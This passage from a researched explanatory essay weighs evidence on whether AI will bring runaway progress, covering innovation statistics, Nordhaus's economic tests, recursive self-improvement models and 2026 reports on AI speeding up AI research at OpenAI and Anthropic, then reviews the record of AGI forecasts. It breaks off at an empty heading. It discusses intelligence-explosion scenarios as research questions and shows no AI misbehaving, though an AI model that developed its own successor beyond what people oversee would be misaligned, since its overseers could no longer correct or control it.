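Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, tried to measure the rate of innovation directly in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600, and he projected that it would reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

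Most of this decline could come from dividing by population. World population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so a constant number of innovations a year would mean a fall of nearly 80% per person. A history book has limited space, and its authors may not list many more events for a recent decade because more people were alive. Huebner's count therefore depends as much on editors' choices as Kurzweil's milestone charts do. If the list is fair, though, it is evidence against the assumption behind the population hyperbola, that more people produce proportionately more ideas.

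*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) used better data. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, or growing 35% a year, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. They also found declines in crop breeding and medical research. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had roughly halved, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country must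 double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Measured in transistors added to a chip, output per researcher in 2014 was more than 100,000 times its level in the early 1970s. The team used percentages because many growth models assume that a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and the data contradict that assumption.

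The finding also explains how both sides could cite Moore's law. Enthusiasts pointed to its steady pace, while sceptics pointed to the much greater research effort needed to maintain it. Such steady growth can continue only as long as research effort keeps multiplying, whether that effort comes from more people or, as many AI companies now hope, from AI.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had funded a large brain-research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they conceded that machines might one day bring about a singularity, but thought this would take a very long time. They described a "complexity brake", which slows progress because scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. Wladawsky-Berger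 (2015), a former senior executive at IBM, called the article the most thoughtful counterargument he had seen.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Its builders could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because neuroscientists had only begun to explain the brain and progress would have to speed up massively.

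A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had adapted, since he cited only the 2001 essay. He also argued that an engineer can ignore most of a natural system's detail, and that someone simulating a pancreas need not reproduce every structure inside its cells. He accused Allen of a specialist's pessimism. Halfway through the 15-year project to sequence the human genome, only 1% was finished, which critics took as a sign of failure. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, so the project was only seven doublings from completion.

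Genome sequencing is a good example of how people misjudge exponential growth, but it is a poor test of the complexity brake because it is one repetitive task that machines do faster each year. Allen and Greaves were writing about understanding, where the next problem may differ in kind from the last. Bloom's team later measured something similar to the brake across several fields.

The dispute about the brain mattered much less than either side foresaw, because large language models came by the third route, building something from scratch. Allen and Greaves were probably right about neuroscience, but AI could advance without it, so their forecast was weaker than it looked. AI's advances still needed rapidly growing amounts of computation, so AI may also have faced a brake.

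### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked what economists would see if an economic singularity were approaching. Cheap computing doesn't guarantee one, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Consumers need goods such as food, and most production needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace these other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people switch to the cheaper input so readily that its share of total cost rises as its price falls. That share shrinks when the elasticity is below 1, and the slowest-improving parts of the economy eventually determine how fast the whole economy grows.

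In his model, workers and information capital (computers, software and so on) produce all output. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and output Y comes to depend on the amount of capital K and its productivity A alone:

Y = cAK

If A grows at a constant rate h, and people reinvest a fraction s of output, then, ignoring depreciation,

growth rate of Y = h + s(Y/K) = h + scA

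Since A keeps rising, the growth rate rises exponentially. Output is therefore a double exponential, like Kurzweil's formula for computing, and never reaches infinity. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation is constant. With an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10% a year, growth exceeds the top of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though workers' share of income falls almost to zero.

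He derived six tests from this model and took a seventh from consumer spending, then applied them all to US data.

| Quantity | What an approaching singularity requires | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them after 1929 | Failed |
| Total factor productivity | Grows ever faster | Averaged 1.3% a year, with no acceleration | Failed |
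| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Failed |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year after 2000 | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
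| Wages | Grow ever faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Failed |

Even the two tests that passed implied a distant date. Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%. If that share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would pass 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

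The tests are good at detecting a transformation already under way in the economy, and they showed no sign of one. They are much less useful for dating a future one. Nordhaus extended slow trends from a period when computers could do only a limited range of jobs, and his elasticity measures how well those computers replaced people. AI that could do most jobs would change that elasticity. Anyone who expected an intelligence explosion could therefore accept all seven results and still expect a singularity well before 2100, though the economic data would not support that forecast.

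### Measured output up to 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, now keeps a running version of these tests. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* covers 12 US indicators and found "no decisive evidence of transformation" in the update of 1 July 2026. Six indicators were neutral, including the growth of output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. Four gave mild evidence, among them interest rates and electricity generation. The two that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. These two correspond to the tests that Nordhaus's data had passed.

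An indicator can count as "strong" evidence without rising any faster than before. The researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019, hold that trend flat at its 2010 level, and simulate how far the indicator would normally stray from it. An indicator that lands in the top 5% of simulations counts as strong evidence, so one that has climbed steadily since the 1990s can qualify. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

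The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of capital per unit of output. If machines become able to run production on their own, each unit of capital should yield more and more output, so the ratio might well fall. So one of his five failed tests may not have been evidence against a singularity.

Economists disagree about whether a productivity boom has begun. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson believed it had. He explains it by a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls as firms spend heavily on reorganizing their work, then rises as they collect the gains. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed to the information and communication industries, where output had risen while employment fell.

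Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). The investment firm doubted that AI had made many workers more productive. Employment had barely grown, and much of the increase in output came from building data centres and other AI equipment, which takes few workers. Such building can raise productivity before anyone uses the equipment to do better work.

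CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* raises another doubt. In the technology boom of the 1990s, rising output drove productivity growth from the first year. In the recent boom, productivity has risen largely because people work fewer hours, as it did during the recession of 2009. AI could still be a cause, since firms that automate may also cut hours.

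AI was also still a small part of most people's work when the rise began. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 4.1% of US working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, the increase in its use would have raised output by about 0.4%, which is too little to explain most of a 2.9% rise.

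Rapid progress in AI is compatible with all of this, because economic statistics measure only what people and firms produce with it. Phil Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, observed that some technologists expect machines will soon do nearly everything people can, while macroeconomic data show little sign of rapid automation. Productivity growth of 2.9% is more than twice the 1.2% a year that Gordon forecast in 2016 for the following 25 years, so his pessimism looks premature. But 2.9% is less than half a percentage point above the average for 1996 to 2004, and output per hour growing at 2.9% a year takes 24 years to double.

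## Does AI that speeds up AI research lead to runaway progress?

AI already speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because its researchers use AI. But progress becomes runaway only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Most forecasts of a near singularity assume this will happen, but nobody has measured it reliably.

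The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the leading companies define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, which the company says has not happened yet and is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) defines it as any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By that broader definition, it has already begun.

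### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that readers can question each step separately. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are:

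1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument doesn't support a particular date. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater could be a war that ends the research or a decision not to build the next machine.

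Progress since 2010 has made the first premise much easier to accept. The second depends on how people build the first AI. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might produce a human-level machine that nobody knows how to improve. Chalmers thought machine learning was more promising, because people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Walsh questioned how likely this was. Learning programs often plateau on a task, and he pointed out that the recent gains in speech and image recognition had come mostly from more data and larger neural networks. That is a fair criticism of half of Chalmers's claim, but the premise needs only one method that keeps working, and larger networks and more data kept producing better models for another decade.

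The third premise is the weakest because it requires a machine's skill at designing machines to grow roughly in proportion to its intelligence. In Walsh's counterexample, each generation improves by only half as much as the last, so a machine can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Good's definition doesn't rule this out, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

### Doubling times that shrink

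In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated how long the explosion would take. Human researchers were doubling computing speed about every two years. In his scenario, machines of human ability take over the research, and their first doubling also takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, the next in three months, and so on, for a total of four years.

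The eleventh doubling in Yudkowsky's series would leave only about 17 hours to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Theorists have since concentrated on software, which doesn't need a factory. The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but sustaining Moore's law took far more researchers over time.

The general condition allows for harder problems. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time researchers double their cumulative research, meaning all the work done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that those chips can run. The next doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, and twice as many researchers do it, so it takes

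2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and the total time is finite. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years | Never |
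| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| Unlimited (Yudkowsky's series) | 0.5 times | 2.0 years | 2 years |

This is the same mathematics as the knowledge equation in Sandberg's survey, with φ equal to 2 − 1/r. Kendiukhov's model also uses an exponent of this kind, and the date it gives depends heavily on that exponent. If the exponent falls from 2 to 1.1 with the same starting growth rate, the wait between human-level AI and infinity grows from two years to about 22.

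### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from fields with records of both effort and results. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide error ranges. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that r for AI research would be about 1.2 when AI took over the work, but thought it could be from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last at the low end of that range, and about 0.6 times as long at the high end.

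They also expected r to fall as software approached its physical limits, so the explosion would eventually stop. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

Research productivity can fall while r stays above 1. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found is about four doublings. Transistor counts doubled more than twenty times over the same four decades, so r for chips was roughly 5.

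The evidence is poor partly because AI companies increased their computing power and research staff together. A statistician who credits all the progress to the staff will overestimate r. Kendiukhov also pointed out that while people design AI, the designers' intelligence stays about the same, so the record does not show how the rate of progress changes when designers become more intelligent. Estimates of r measure the effect of more human research, and a forecaster has to assume that better machine researchers would affect progress in the same way.

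AI researchers are divided on the argument as a whole. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half gave it an even chance or better of being broadly correct, including about three in ten who called it likely or very likely. The respondents answered in 2023, before AI did much research.

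### Walsh's other objections, ten years later

Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that runaway progress would follow. He adapted Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog, arguing that it still wouldn't learn chess. The example counts against forecasters who treat calculations per second as intelligence, but not against Yudkowsky's series, in which the machines can already do research before they speed up.

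He also objected that human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, and that there is no reason for it to be a tipping point. Some proponents answer that people are the only animals able to design intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process, which is the question in dispute. He is right that being human is not special in itself, but the point at which machines can replace people in research matters in practice because people do that research now.

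Another objection, which Walsh considered among the strongest, is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improved programs had not improved deep learning, and every advance in the algorithms had come from people. People also struggle to improve their own intelligence. Raw scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over a century, and raising one's own score is as hard as ever.

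This was true in 2016 but is now only partly true. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that this changed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

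Walsh's last two objections are that intelligence might have a natural limit, as the size of primates' social groups seems to, and that some problems grow harder faster than any computer can improve. If solving a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more piece. These limits are real, but Walsh conceded that nothing shows they lie near human intelligence. A limit far above that level would eventually stop an intelligence explosion but would not prevent one from starting. Walsh also noted that AI programs usually get by with good approximate answers, as human researchers do.

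### Chips, experiments and the work left over

Even if AI improves only software, it still needs computers to test its ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows and the supply of chips does not, the researchers will have to wait for computing time. Nordhaus raised a similar question about the whole economy when he asked whether cheap thinking can replace the other inputs to production. Optimists expect better researchers to choose more informative experiments and run them on smaller models. Sceptics reply that some methods work on small models but fail on large ones, so large-scale tests are eventually necessary.

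OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing assigned to them for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the idle chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This suggests that they had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on.

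Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over more than nine-tenths of the work, including choosing what to study. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

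This brake weakens as AI learns to do more kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who still felt better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

### Time horizons and real work

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do such work is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it by timing paid professionals on its tasks and fitting a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model may finish in minutes.

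In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that AI models' task-completion time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, so growth was fast but the doubling time was not shrinking. Newer models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure reliably, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

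Several measures of AI ability show a clear acceleration. Epoch AI links it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed this technique before AI agents could do much research, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Epoch also warns that the acceleration may be limited to programming, mathematics and other work whose answers a computer can check.

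METR's tasks are mostly of that kind. METR describes them as self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks. The professionals whose times serve as the human baseline were also new to each task, so someone who knew the project would finish sooner.

OpenAI's figures come from its own researchers' requests. The share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose between March and October 2026.

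| Human time the task would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models might not explain the whole rise.

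A METR-style curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The same calculation for March gives roughly 50 minutes, which implies a doubling about every five months. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they suggest that agents are improving quickly at real research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam used a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He calculated about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. By the same standard, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours on METR's benchmark in early 2026, and extrapolations based on that benchmark were 33 and 41 times higher than Naam's figures. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. His comparison is a good reason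 not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely delegate. However, a researcher who can easily check the results may still gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

According to Winsome Marketing's summary of a report by Anthropic, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and its engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up of a piece of research code, while a skilled person manages about fourfold in four to eight hours. In April, Claude carried out an entire safety research project, from proposing hypotheses to running the experiments, without instructions at each step.

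None of these figures measures how fast models improve. Code is an input to research, and engineers may write more of it simply because it has become easier to produce. METR's investigation from August to October is more useful because it looked at results, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

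METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR said the measured speed-up could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

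Others doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. Naam pointed out that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, and cited an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a smaller change. It rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. Because the two periods overlap, this comparison understates any recent acceleration.

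Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and that publishing the causes could show competitors how to go faster.

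### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized a similar staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's 2025 study, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower.

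OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that discourages exaggeration. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output depended only on its size, giving up 40% of its people would mean that agents made everyone else about 1.7 times as productive. Meanwhile, the agents' working time per researcher had risen 11-fold since May. More machine labour clearly helps, but it raises productivity far less than proportionally, as one would expect if experiments and human judgement limit the pace of research.

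METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that further acceleration was a significant risk. But its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the result. Interviewees also said that AI mostly assisted people and rarely made important advances alone.

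The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a bolder conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He noted that informed forecasters had been too cautious, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is a reason to take fast scenarios seriously, but extrapolation assumes that the remaining research tasks will be as easy to automate as the ones AI has already taken over.

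If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays there, the result is a steeper exponential, which never runs away. A self-sustaining loop requires the models produced by this faster research to raise the pace again, without a matching increase in staff or chips. Kendiukhov suggested looking for the change early, because if AI contributes to its own design before it matches human engineers, its progress should start to bend upwards on a logarithmic chart. The shape of the bend would help show whether growth was becoming hyperbolic. Anthropic's index has bent upwards, but it has only a year of data since the change, and a one-time increase in pace would look much the same.

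## How well have the dated forecasts held up?

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early dates passed without it. Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, and most have moved their dates earlier. In November 2026, well-known forecasters still differed by more than a decade, partly because they were predicting different events.

### Do people pick dates within their own lifetimes?

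In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed that forecasters choose their dates by wishful thinking. His Maes–Garreau law holds that most favourable predictions about a future technology fall near the last year the forecaster could still be alive to enjoy it. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT had looked for people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she plotted each predicted date against the year the forecaster would turn seventy, and the two matched every time. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope among believers in the singularity while writing his book *Radical Evolution*.

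These stories cover a small circle of people, and the law fits the best-known forecasters unevenly. Good's deadline was the end of the twentieth century, and he turned 84 in its last month. Adams would have been 83 in 1921. But Bostrom will be only 60 in 2033, and Solomonoff would have turned 110 in the year his figures lead to. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, but he expects medicine to extend his life and may well count that as within his lifetime, so the law is hard to test on him.

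Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a much larger group. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of any range, and if a forecaster dated only superintelligence or a lesser kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. This makes the predictions comparable but loses information. For example, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which has passed although the range has not yet ended.

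Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17% would have fallen within that ten-year window. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on the same data. If people chose dates near the ends of their lives, as the law claims, older forecasters should expect a much shorter wait than younger ones. The correlation between age and expected wait was practically zero (−0.017), so the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

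### Always twenty years away

The data gave more support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. A date in that range is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but nobody can refute it during the researcher's career.

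Experts also disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years between their dates, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar spread of waiting times. This similarity is suggestive, but the sample is small, and predictions with very long waits could not have failed by 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala thought the forecasts were unreliable because of the task itself. Experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind", meaning a large amount of known work, from insight. Engineers can estimate how long grind will take, and Moore's law describes the combined result of many such efforts, but nobody can estimate in the same way when someone will have a new idea. An argument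 that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed works only if no new ideas are needed, and most forecasters who made the argument never showed that none were.

### Kurzweil's own score and other people's

Kurzweil made enough short-term predictions to get the feedback that most AI forecasters lack. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called the other 12 "essentially correct" because they were only a few years from coming true and he had been predicting by decade.

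Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked outsiders to repeat the exercise. He divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from the website Youtopia, did the same. In 2020 he had 34 volunteers rate 105 statements from the book's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

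| Target year and assessors | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as computers. Anyone who takes "computer" to mean a laptop will mark both predictions as false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also criticised such loose wording for making his record hard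 to score.

The score also depends on how predictions are split into separate statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one point out of two, for predicting that something would stay the same. Splitting can also lower his score, because one mistake counts as four if three other statements depend on it. Some volunteers may also not have known what was already on sale.

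Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The evidence is stronger for the poor self-assessment than for the acceptable forecasting. Armstrong argued that getting even 30% right was far better than chance, because the predictions were quite specific. But nobody knows how many a well-informed reader would have got right in the 1990s.

Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. He expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people would think the caller was in the room, and the volunteers unanimously judged this false. They gave the best marks to his prediction that an underclass would still exist, and also rated highly his much less obvious forecast in 1999 that privacy would remain a major issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

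In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's post observed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done better on software. Speech recognition and translation had begun to match his descriptions only in the previous few years. This is mildly encouraging for his 2029 date, which depends mostly on software. Many of his misses may also have been merely early, but a prediction that comes true late doesn't necessarily support his theory. For example, his predictions that most meetings and most teaching would happen remotely were false in 2019 and true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

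### Surveys of researchers

Armstrong and Sotala's database covers only people who chose to publish a date. Surveys also include researchers who would not have volunteered one. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential survey in 2012 and 2013, and Katja Grace and her colleagues have since surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. The table gives the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, according to the typical respondent or, for Grace's surveys, the combined forecast.

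| Survey | Respondents | Year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The two surveys asked different questions, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not show that experts became more pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace's team asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard.

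The last three surveys used the same definition, and almost all the change in their estimates came in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023, the 2061 estimate had moved 14 years earlier, whereas it would have slipped to 2068 if AI were always the same distance away. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 1,714 people who answered this question in 2023 also implied a 10% chance by 2027.

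Small changes in wording can shift forecasts more than years of progress in AI. In 2023 Grace's team asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and nothing researchers know about AI could justify so large a gap. People also give earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when asked for the chance by a particular year.

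### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecasts at any time, so its dates respond to news faster than surveys do. In 2020 its forecasters expected general AI in about 50 years. By early 2025 their median was 2031, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours. A year later it was July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence*.

Metaculus also had a question on "weakly general" AI, and its forecast in early 2026 was February 2028. To qualify, a system must pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The question with the later date requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. The difference of more than five years is reasonable, since building the car requires a capable robot. But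 people often quote either date as "when Metaculus expects AGI".

Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have been much more cautious. A panel of 43 gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. But a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. *Futures of Intelligence* cites an analysis of AI test results from 2022 to 2025 showing that both superforecasters and AI experts had systematically underestimated progress.

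### AI 2027 and its revisions

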